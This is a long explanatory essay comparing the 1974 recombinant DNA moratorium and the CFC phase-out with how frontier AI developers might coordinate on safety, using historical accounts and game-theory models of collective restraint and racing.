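# Fast Safety Coordination in Few-Actor Industries: The Recombinant DNA Moratorium, the CFC Phase-Out and Frontier AI

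## What are the two cases, and why are they compared with AI?

Safety coordination means that competing organisations accept the same restraint on something dangerous. Two episodes from the last century are often cited as evidence that this can happen quickly when the organisations are few. In 1974 biologists around the world stopped certain genetic experiments after eleven of their colleagues published a letter asking them to. In 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of the industrial gases called CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them. Both episodes now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because only a handful of companies, usually called frontier AI developers, train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Several of these companies' leaders said in 2026 that the industry should slow down.

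### Recombinant DNA and CFCs

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, and that a living cell can then copy. The cell is often *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Researchers hoped for discoveries and for drugs such as insulin made by bacteria (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*), but they feared creating a new disease by accident. *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a gene for antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, might spread from a laboratory into the population. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at that year's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting, asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The Academy's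 president turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist whose own work had already raised the question. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) then asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment until they understood the hazard better or could contain it. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the research, issued those rules in July 1976.

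Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulation and spray cans. Their chlorine destroys stratospheric ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet-B radiation that scientists link to skin cancer, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) explains. Scientists proposed the theory in 1974, according to a timeline in the trade magazine PCT. SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as spray-can propellants, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ozone Protection*, and US agencies banned most such uses in 1978. In 1985 scientists observed that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned, and in September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that committed them to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998. DuPont's chairman still refused a request from three US senators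 to stop making the gases, but three weeks later, in March 1988, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records. Governments later tightened the treaty to require developed countries to end their consumption of CFCs from 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 1 January 2010, according to the United Nations Development Programme.

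### When does the clock start?

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard first raised | 1973: scientists at the Gordon Conference ask the National Academy to act | 1974: scientists propose that CFCs damage the ozone layer |
| First restraint | July 1974: Berg and colleagues ask for a halt to two types of experiment | 1975: SC Johnson announces that it will drop CFC propellants |
| Near-universal restraint | July 1974 to February 1975: laboratories observe the moratorium | 1996 in developed countries, 2010 in developing countries |
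| Binding rules | July 1976: NIH guidelines, a condition of NIH funding | 1978: US spray-can ban; 1989: Montreal Protocol in force; phase-out dates of 1996 and 2010 |

The biologists look very fast if the count starts when the letter was published, because the moratorium (an agreed temporary stop to a defined activity) began at once. Starting from the Gordon Conference adds about a year, and the period from that conference to the NIH guidelines was about three years. The count could reasonably start even earlier, because before Berg published his first recombinant DNA paper in 1972, his colleague Robert Pollack warned him that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, and Berg postponed further work with the molecules he had made.

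The publication date is also a little misleading as a starting point, because biologists had already been discussing the letter for weeks. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, outlined its likely recommendations at a workshop in Ghent in May 1974 and found general agreement. David Baltimore, another signatory, did the same at Cold Spring Harbor in New York State a few days later. Some of the scientists most affected by the letter therefore had about two months to get used to the idea before it appeared in *Science*.

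The choice of starting point matters far more for CFCs. DuPont went from refusal to agreement in three weeks, which makes the case sound quick. But scientists had proposed the theory fourteen years earlier, and DuPont was only promising to act in the future. According to a later EPA timeline, DuPont announced in 1993 that it would halt CFC production by the end of 1994. Developed countries phased out CFCs 22 years after the theory was proposed, and developing countries 36 years after. The deadline for developed countries came a little over eight years after the treaty was signed, which is respectable for a worldwide industry but slow by the standards of AI, where a company may release several generations of model in that time.

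According to the Union of International Associations, world consumption of CFCs fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996, a drop of about 85 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore came well before the final deadline.

The table also shows that the two cases ran in opposite order. Biologists stopped two years before binding rules came, whereas near-universal restraint on CFCs followed binding rules. Aerosol sprays are the one partial exception. Releases of CFCs from aerosols fell by about two-fifths, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Many producers had switched to other propellants or to mechanical pumps before the federal ban took effect. This was substantial restraint without a binding rule, though most of the releases continued.

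### The claim, and the race

People usually cite these cases to argue that AI developers could adopt a safety measure quickly because there are few of them. One example is an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Tom Dlal posted a note in September 2024 to mark the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol. One participant objected that the treaty addressed an "exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and easy substitutes, and so was a poor guide to harder problems such as AI. The reply was that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in a single country, and that pausing them for a little while "wouldn't actually be that hard".

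The DNA case has had more attention lately. In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, Fountain (2026) presented Asilomar to American radio listeners as an example of biologists solving the same kind of problem that AI companies now face. A report from the research organisation RAND uses genetic engineering as one of four historical analogues for governing AI, alongside nuclear technology, the Internet and encryption.

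The developers are rivals in a race, which counts against the claim. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July 2026. ("Pacing" is the companies' word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.) The signatories asked Washington to back an international framework and acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any single laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all held back, yet each does better for itself by going ahead whatever the others do. Companies that go ahead while others hold back are free riders, because they benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves.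 The same logic applies between countries, and American developers and policymakers fear that a slowdown in the United States alone would hand the lead to China. Oh reaches the same diagnosis in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late*, but counts Asilomar among the hopeful precedents.

In another version of the objection, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also stresses that many of the DNA researchers were academics who collaborated across universities, whereas most AI developers work for private companies.

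This is a serious difficulty for the DNA case. It is less of one for CFCs, since DuPont and its competitors were selling a product for profit. The problem there, as the forum participant noted, is that customers could buy something else. "Easy" may be too strong, because DuPont made its promise conditional on substitutes that were not yet ready, but the company did expect to have something to sell afterwards. The biologists stopped without a substitute but were mostly not commercial rivals, while the chemical companies were rivals but expected a substitute. Neither case shows commercial rivals stopping with nothing to replace what they gave up, which an AI slowdown may require.

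### Pausing, replacing and adopting a known fix

Part of the confusion about speed comes from using one word, "coordination", for three different acts.

A pause stops an activity for a time without replacing it. It can begin on the day people agree to it, because nobody has to invent or install anything. Those who pause lose time, which hurts most when a competitor carries on, and they need some condition for ending the pause. The 1974 moratorium was a pause. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing it with the later debate on gene editing, describes it as a temporary ban that the Asilomar conference refined and partly lifted.

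The pause was also narrower than people tend to remember. Berg and colleagues asked for a halt to two types of experiment. One was building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to each other) that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria that lacked them. The other was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They conceded that they were judging potential risk with few experimental data, and that some worthwhile research would suffer. The National Library of Medicine speaks more loosely of a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and says that everyone observed it but gives no count of laboratories. Biologists everywhere seem to have accepted a short stop to a small, defined set of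 experiments.

The CFC phase-out replaced a product, so the business could continue. Chemists must find a substitute, companies must build or convert plants, and customers must change their equipment, so the pace of a replacement depends on engineering as much as on willingness. This explains why DuPont could announce its decision to phase out CFCs in 1988 and still be making them in 1993. A company that has a good substitute may lose little by the change, or even gain.

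The third act is adopting a known fix, a safety measure that already exists and works. The only questions are what it costs and whether every company will pay. If the measure is cheap and improves the product, each company has its own reason to adopt it and hardly needs an agreement. If it is expensive, competitive pressure to skip it returns. Both historical cases include some adoption of known fixes, though not in the events that made them famous. For example, the spray-can makers who switched to other propellants or pumps in the 1970s were adopting alternatives that already existed.

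The 1976 NIH guidelines similarly graded laboratories' physical precautions from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, which required measures such as airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, all already familiar from work with the most dangerous microbes. They also set a biological scale, whose middle level, EK2, required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The DNA case therefore began as a pause and ended with laboratories adopting both familiar and new precautions.

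Current proposals for AI mix the acts similarly. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and developers have since held back some of their own work. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan whose first step is to place independent safety reviewers inside the companies with employee-like access. Such reviewers are usually called embedded evaluators, and bringing them in is closer to adopting a known fix. Replacement would mean a different way of building AI that was safer and sold about as well. The 1974 moratorium is at most evidence about a short, limited pause in AI. It provides little evidence about how quickly companies would adopt a permanent and costly safety measure, though people often apply the claim about a few developers to such measures too.

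### Seven candidate conditions

Writers give several reasons for the restraint in the two cases. The National Library of Medicine points to the scientists' sense of professional obligation and the NIH's power to withhold money. Michigan Public (2025) reports that lawyers at Asilomar warned of less sympathetic outsiders stepping in if the scientists did not take the lead. For CFCs, the UIA lists among other factors that scientists could trace the damage to a single group of substances and that industry developed alternatives at acceptable cost. Oh notes that nuclear arms inspectors can watch large enrichment plants, and doubts whether anyone could monitor data centres as easily.

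Explanations like these and the law on agreements between competitors suggest seven conditions that might make fast coordination possible, though some may turn out to matter little.

- Coverage: the participants include nearly everyone able to do the dangerous thing.
- A chokepoint: all the actors depend on some funder, supplier or regulator who can make them comply.
- An agreed sign of harm: the actors accept the same evidence that the danger is real.
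- A substitute: some other product or method lets the business or research go on without the harmful one.
- Visible compliance: rivals or outsiders can tell whether each actor is keeping its word.
- An outside threat: the actors expect something worse, such as harsh legislation, if they do nothing.
- Legal permission to agree: competition law and other rules allow rivals to settle on a restraint together.

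Two cases are too few to show which of the seven conditions matter, particularly when both ended in restraint. A condition present in both may have made no difference, and one missing from either may be essential elsewhere. Small groups that tried to hold back and failed are more informative, as are small groups that cooperated very well to avoid a safety measure.

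## Why would a small number of actors make restraint easier?

The seven conditions do not include the number of actors, although the claim that AI developers could agree quickly rests mainly on there being few of them. Economists have reasons for thinking that small groups restrain themselves more easily, but those reasons depend on assumptions, and a small group that does not meet them may do no better than a large one.

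### Shared goods and large enough subgroups

The best-known argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns shared goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. Safety is often such a good, so members can free ride on others' efforts. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives only part of the benefit.

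Suppose a safety measure costs 30 million dollars and is worth 120 million to an industry. If the industry has three equal companies, each gains 40 million, so any one of them would rather pay the full cost than go without the measure. If it has six, each gains 20 million, so none will pay for it alone, although the measure is still worth four times its cost.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it for everyone alone. In an "intermediate" group nobody gains that much, but the members notice when one of them stops contributing and may stop in response. Olson thought such a group might or might not get what it wanted, and would need some agreement to do so. In a very large group nobody notices when a member stops, so nobody contributes without coercion or a separate reward. Frontier AI developers are probably an intermediate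 group, so under Olson's theory they could coordinate but would not necessarily do so.

Olson treated markets differently, because when firms restrict their output to raise the price, a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take the customers they give up. Such a group usually needs every firm to join, so any holdout can demand a large share of the gains. AI has features of both situations. A lower risk of disaster benefits everybody, but the customers and technical lead that one company gives up may go to a rival.

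The economist Thomas Schelling asked how many people must hold back before doing so is worth their while. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), he described a group of identical people who each do better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but who all gain when others hold back. He used k for the smallest number who can hold back together and be better off than if nobody had, even while everyone else carries on. The free riders do better still.

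One of his examples is a harbour that clogs if more than 40 ships use it at once. If there are 100 shipowners with one ship each, the harbour stays clear when 90 of them agree to sail only a third of the time, because 30 of their ships and the 10 outsiders' ships make 40. If there are 120 owners, all of them have to join, because a third of 120 is 40. Adding 20 owners raises the share who must take part from 90 per cent to 100.

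The number of outsiders matters when they can undo what the participants gain. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, no matter how many other ships use the light. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the rest cannot gain by holding back, however many they are, and the whales they spare let outsiders catch more. Restraint on a dangerous technology is more like whaling if one outsider's accident could harm everybody, and more like the lighthouse if each participant mostly reduces a risk that its own work creates.

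### How soon do the others find out?

Olson's and Schelling's simplest cases leave out time. Companies compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks its word by going back to unrestrained competition. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission's competition department, works out when this threat is enough for firms to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The same calculation applies when firms hold back for a good cause.

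Suppose n equal firms share a yearly gain G from restraint. Let d be the yearly discount factor, so a firm values a dollar next year as much as d dollars today. A patient firm has a d close to 1. If a firm can borrow freely at 10 per cent interest, its d is about 0.91.

A firm that holds back receives G/n every year. The total value of this to the firm today is

(G/n)(1 + d + d² + …) = G / (n(1 − d)).

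A firm that cheats takes the whole of G for L years. Then the others find out, restraint ends, and the cheat's extra gains end with it. Cheating is therefore worth

G(1 + d + … + d^(L−1)) = G(1 − d^L) / (1 − d).

Restraint holds if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as breaking it. Dividing both sides by G/(1 − d) leaves 1/n ≥ 1 − d^L, or

**d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

The formula also works when L is a fraction of a year, since one can do the same sum in months. Ivaldi and colleagues derived the effect of the number of firms when a cheat gets one period's head start and, separately, the effect of a longer head start when there are only two firms. The table gives the lowest yearly discount factor at which restraint holds.

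| Number of firms | Cheating shows after a year | After six months | After one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Having fewer actors clearly makes restraint easier, but detecting cheating quickly can matter more. If cheating takes a year to detect, two firms can sustain restraint as long as they value next year's money at half of today's or more, whereas twenty firms must value it at 95 per cent or more. Cutting the number of firms from twenty to six lowers this threshold from 95 to 83 per cent. Keeping all twenty but detecting cheating within a month lowers it to 54 per cent, which makes restraint about as easy as it is for two firms that take a year to detect cheating. With six firms and one-month detection, the threshold is 11 per cent, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of almost 800 per cent,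 and very few companies are that impatient.

This is encouraging for AI if a company can tell within weeks that a rival has broken an agreement, which depends on detection methods that are still uncertain. L must also include the time the others need to respond. If they learn after a month that a rival has secretly trained a better model, but need another eleven months to catch up, then L is about a year.

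Restraint is also harder when decisions are large and infrequent. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion between suppliers. Large, infrequent orders gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting its rivals, and the rivals had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. An expensive training run that happens once or twice a year is more like a bulk order than a daily pricing decision.

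The assumption that firms are equal also makes restraint look too easy. A firm that receives only a twentieth of the gains is as tempted to cheat as each of twenty equal firms, even if it has only five rivals. In this model, the weakest firm can therefore undermine restraint even in a small group. Olson expected unequal groups to do better, because the largest member may be willing to cover the others' share. The results differ because a laggard in this model can take the leaders' customers, whereas in Olson's case it only fails to contribute.

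Finally, the condition only shows that restraint is possible. Firms that could sustain it may still compete as hard as they can, because each expects the others to. Ivaldi and colleagues state that theory cannot predict which outcome an industry will reach.

### When a short lead wins for good

The threat of punishment works only if the cheat still has something to lose after the others find out. Suppose instead that, by then, there is a chance q that the cheat has won permanently and will keep the whole of G for ever. Adding this to the value of cheating changes the condition to

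(1 − q) × d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If q is 1, the left side is zero and restraint fails for any group of two or more firms, however patient they are and however quickly they catch a cheat. Even if d is 1, six firms cannot sustain restraint when q is above one in six, while two firms can sustain it with q as high as one in two, so small numbers still help a little.

Ivaldi and colleagues describe several markets with this problem. Where customers prefer whatever other customers use, as with some software, a firm that briefly undercuts its rivals may win the whole market and keep it. Where factories last for decades, a firm that builds early leaves its rivals to adjust to capacity already in place. They cite a study of the paper industry that found no scope for collusion over capacity if demand is constant and plants do not wear out. If demand grows or plants wear out, the answer is less clear, because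 the firm that moved first can later be overtaken.

Rapid innovation weakens restraint even when nobody cheats. In one paper's example of two firms, if the chance that an outsider's invention drives both from the market is above 50 per cent in each period, the firms have too little future together for any threat to matter. The paper also calls collusion over research and development "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily see each other's projects, results are uncertain and projects take a long time.

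These comparisons are discouraging for AI, where restraint would apply to research and development. But Ivaldi and colleagues were considering firms that coordinate without an explicit agreement. AI developers that made an open agreement could also agree to inspections. People also disagree about whether a lead in AI would be permanent. If rivals usually catch up within months, q may be small and the ordinary condition applies. If an early lead lets a company use its AI to build better AI faster than anyone else can, q may be large. A developer's willingness to hold back could therefore depend heavily on its beliefs about recursive self-improvement.

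### A race with no second round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins and there is no later round. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

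A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

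s = µ / (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, and halving the enmity between teams helps as much as halving their number. A higher µ also helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams in their model more information. The next table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, which means the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

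| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, six teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 71% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 72% |

In the model, knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. The safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, since only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When µ, the importance of skill, is 10, for example, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two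 teams and 0.7 per cent for six.

The finding on knowledge is compatible with the earlier result that quick detection helps, because the rivals learn different things in each case. In the repeated game, they learn whether someone has broken a promise, and they can respond. In the race, they learn how close the competition is, but they have made no promises and will have no chance to respond. In practice the same inspection might reveal both, so an agreement on AI would ideally let inspectors confirm that a company had kept to a limit without telling its rivals how far it had progressed. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy about progress can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

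The model is a thought experiment with no data behind it. It treats every team as equally hostile to every other, reduces safety to a single number and has all teams choose once. It also leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest friendlier teams could use to escape the race. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts. The more dependable lesson is that fewer competitors usually help, but six hostile teams can still run a very high risk.

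### When a substitute makes restraint pay

So far, every company could gain by cheating, but a good substitute can remove that incentive. The payoffs below are invented and show one company's yearly profit in two industries.

| | Rivals carry on | Rivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute: company carries on | 2 | 6 |
| No substitute: company stops | 0 | 4 |
| Good substitute: company carries on | 2 | 3 |
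| Good substitute: company stops | 1 | 5 |

Without a substitute, the company earns 2 more by carrying on than by stopping, whatever its rivals do. Yet each company would earn 4 if they all stopped, compared with 2 if they all carried on. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so restraint needs the threat of punishment or an enforceable rule to last.

With a good substitute, a company that switches alone loses a little because its rivals keep selling the cheaper old product. But once the rivals have switched, customers redesign their equipment around the new product, and a company that stays behind earns 3 instead of 5. No company then wants to go back, so they don't need to monitor each other for cheating. If the substitute is better still, a company will switch without waiting for the others.

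Schelling made the same distinction between choices that enforce themselves once people expect them and choices that need coercion or a binding contract. His opening example, ice hockey helmets, shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Players in 1969 went without helmets partly because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," one told *Newsweek*. Some may have needed only assurance that everyone would change together. Others believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and they might have taken it off once the rule lapsed. Governments can also change the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol did for producers that had not volunteered.

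Having few actors gives each firm a larger stake in keeping an agreement that it could profit from breaking. If firms can instead profit from a substitute, small numbers mainly make it easier for them all to move at about the same time. DuPont expected to have substitutes to sell, so its decision on CFCs is weak evidence that small numbers alone would have been enough. Small numbers can hardly explain the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium either, since laboratories in many countries could have done the experiments.

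## Why did laboratories observe the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium, and what replaced it?

If the small number of actors does not explain why biologists stopped the experiments in 1974, other conditions must. The order of events helps to narrow these down, because some of the usual explanations rely on pressures that scientists felt only after the moratorium had begun.

### From one halted experiment to a published letter

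The worldwide pause grew out of a pause in one laboratory. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy its genes in *E. coli* to find out what they did. She described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, then telephoned Berg with the warning about tumour genes mentioned earlier. Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. His group had already joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody put the result into a living cell.

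Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers but never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). The restraint therefore remained private. While Berg's group kept its recombinant molecules out of living cells, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen worked with bacterial plasmids, which involved no tumour virus, and in March 1973 showed that the genes they had joined would multiply in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset, because his group had lost the credit for being first to clone a gene. Yi argues that Berg's suspension had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer their opening. The episode is a small example of what one actor can lose by holding back alone, although Cohen and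 Boyer were not quite free riders, since they were not doing the experiment that Berg had given up.

Boyer described the method at the Gordon Conference in June 1973. Younger scientists there were especially worried, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of what the affair might teach people concerned about AI. The Gordon Conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, and asked for an expert panel. *Science* published their letter that September.

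Meanwhile, other laboratories were preparing to use the method. Scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials. He recalled that they would describe "some kind of horror experiment" and turn out not to have considered the risks, according to *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025), a magazine history of the affair. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of those who asked for plasmids were planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. His decision to abandon it therefore no longer protected anyone. In April 1974 the panel that the Academy had asked him to lead met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and agreed to call for a temporary ban. Its letter appeared on 26 July, about three years after Pollack's telephone call.

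### Two types of experiment, or three?

Historians disagree about how many types of experiment the moratorium delayed. Grace counts three, whereas Yi counts two. The panel's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, lists only two, but Type 1 has two parts. One is giving bacteria an antibiotic-resistance or toxin gene that their strain lacks. The other is building plasmids that combine resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such plasmids already exist in nature. Type 2 is joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself.

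The moratorium covered two types of experiment, or three if the parts of Type 1 are counted separately. It did not cover experiments with ordinary animal DNA, which the panel asked colleagues only to weigh carefully. Copying frog DNA in bacteria, as Morrow had done, was work of this kind and could continue. According to Grace, the panel kept its list short partly because other scientists would be more likely to accept a short one.

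The panel also prepared for the end of the pause. It asked the NIH's director to consider appointing a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting early in 1975. According to Distillations, James Watson, one of the signatories, had suggested the meeting as a way to limit the delay. Laboratories that complied therefore knew roughly when they could make their case.

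### How complete was compliance?

Grace concluded that everybody observed the moratorium, including those who disagreed with it. The National Library of Medicine agrees, though it notes that many scientists protested. Specialist histories offer little reason to doubt this. Grace draws heavily on *Genetic Alchemy*, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy. Yi, who uses both Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright, describes in detail a later breach of the rules but mentions none of the moratorium. However, nobody enforced the moratorium, so the claim that everybody observed it can only mean that no breach came to light.

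There is some reason to think a breach would have come to light. Academic biologists benefited from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and a paper about a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to the whole field. In terms of the repeated game described earlier, it was hard to gain from cheating without revealing it. This protection would be weaker in AI, because a company can use or sell a more capable model without explaining how it built the model.

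### Why did they comply?

The signatories had unusual standing. Grace notes Krimsky's remark that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". They were also giving something up. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most practical experience of the method, both signed, and David Baltimore set aside his studies of poliovirus. The signatories probably had some practical leverage too, because many newcomers would have needed help from Boyer or Cohen. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that carried it into bacteria.

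The field was also small enough for personal standing to matter. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes molecular biologists as a largely self-regulating network with shared goals and a common ethic, in which scientists judged one another's grant proposals. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. This differs somewhat from the claim that people make about AI, because many laboratories could have done the experiments, but the number of people whose good opinion counted was much smaller.

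Scientists observed the moratorium even though funding agencies did not make it a condition of their grants, so funding is a weaker explanation than it seems. A few agencies could have punished almost anyone who carried on. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines, notes that the agency was a major source of money for American molecular biologists and also supported laboratories in Europe, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris. Britain's Medical Research Council paid for much of the work in the leading British laboratories. Some scientists may have worried about their next grant, but control over funding was much more important for the rules that followed.

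Fear of being sued cannot have started the moratorium either, because the lawyers who frightened the scientists spoke at Asilomar, seven months after it began. Fear of legislation is a more plausible cause. According to Distillations, *Science* had already published a warning that research might suffer if the public came to doubt scientists' sense of responsibility. But the same fear could also be a reason to keep quiet, since Philip Abelson, the journal's editor, worried that the debate would disturb the public needlessly and lead to restrictions on all research.

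Commercial pressure existed but was weak. Boyer did not found Genentech, which would make insulin in bacteria, until April 1976. But Cohen had submitted an invention disclosure to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter he had signed appeared, and the university applied for a patent on the basic method that November, during the moratorium. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion. Applying for a patent did not break the moratorium, but it meant that two of the signatories were staking a claim to the technology while asking others to hold back.

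Some Europeans were already suspicious. Charles Weissmann, who directed Zürich's institute for molecular biology, recalled in 1975 that someone had accused the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which they would keep exploiting their early results while the moratorium stopped others from taking up the method. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Weissmann did not say that the charge was fair. Protecting an early lead was probably not the main motive, since Berg had stopped his own work before anybody asked for a general pause. But the charge is understandable, because a pause usually hurts those who already have results less than those still trying to get them.

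The moratorium also lasted only seven months, and biologists who complied could continue permitted work. Watson regretted signing well before it ended. Complete compliance over such a short period is therefore weak evidence about how long the restraint would have held if the conference had failed.

### Asilomar replaces the pause with containment

The Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Baltimore opened it by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of recombinant DNA. The organisers doubted that the participants would agree even on the remaining subjects. Watson wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, later complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied microorganisms.

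On the last evening several lawyers spoke, including Roger Dworkin, who explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. The organisers then worked late into the night on a statement. They had meant to present it as their own, without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting and approved the statement overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it, according to Grace.

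Watson thought nobody could measure the risks, and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Cohen and Boyer objected to how the conference had reached its decisions. Drawing on their accounts, the scientist and author Henry Bourne has suggested that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they thought. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote and declined to publish at length the views of a working group that disagreed with it. The near-unanimous vote may therefore exaggerate how much the participants agreed, although fear alone is unlikely to explain so large a majority.

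The 1974 panel had said that work could resume once scientists better understood the hazards or had adequate means of containing them. The conference relied on containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. They proposed four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk, and said that both the precautions and the risk estimates should be revised as knowledge improved.

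| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Making new combinations that are unlikely to be more harmful than the original organism | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
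| Moderate | Work that could well produce a significantly harmful organism | Also gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Also airlocks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids |

The weakened organisms were the newest part of the scheme. Airlocks and cabinets only make an escape less likely, but a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory should do little harm even if it escapes. Berg and colleagues expected such organisms to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and the participants agreed to share them freely.

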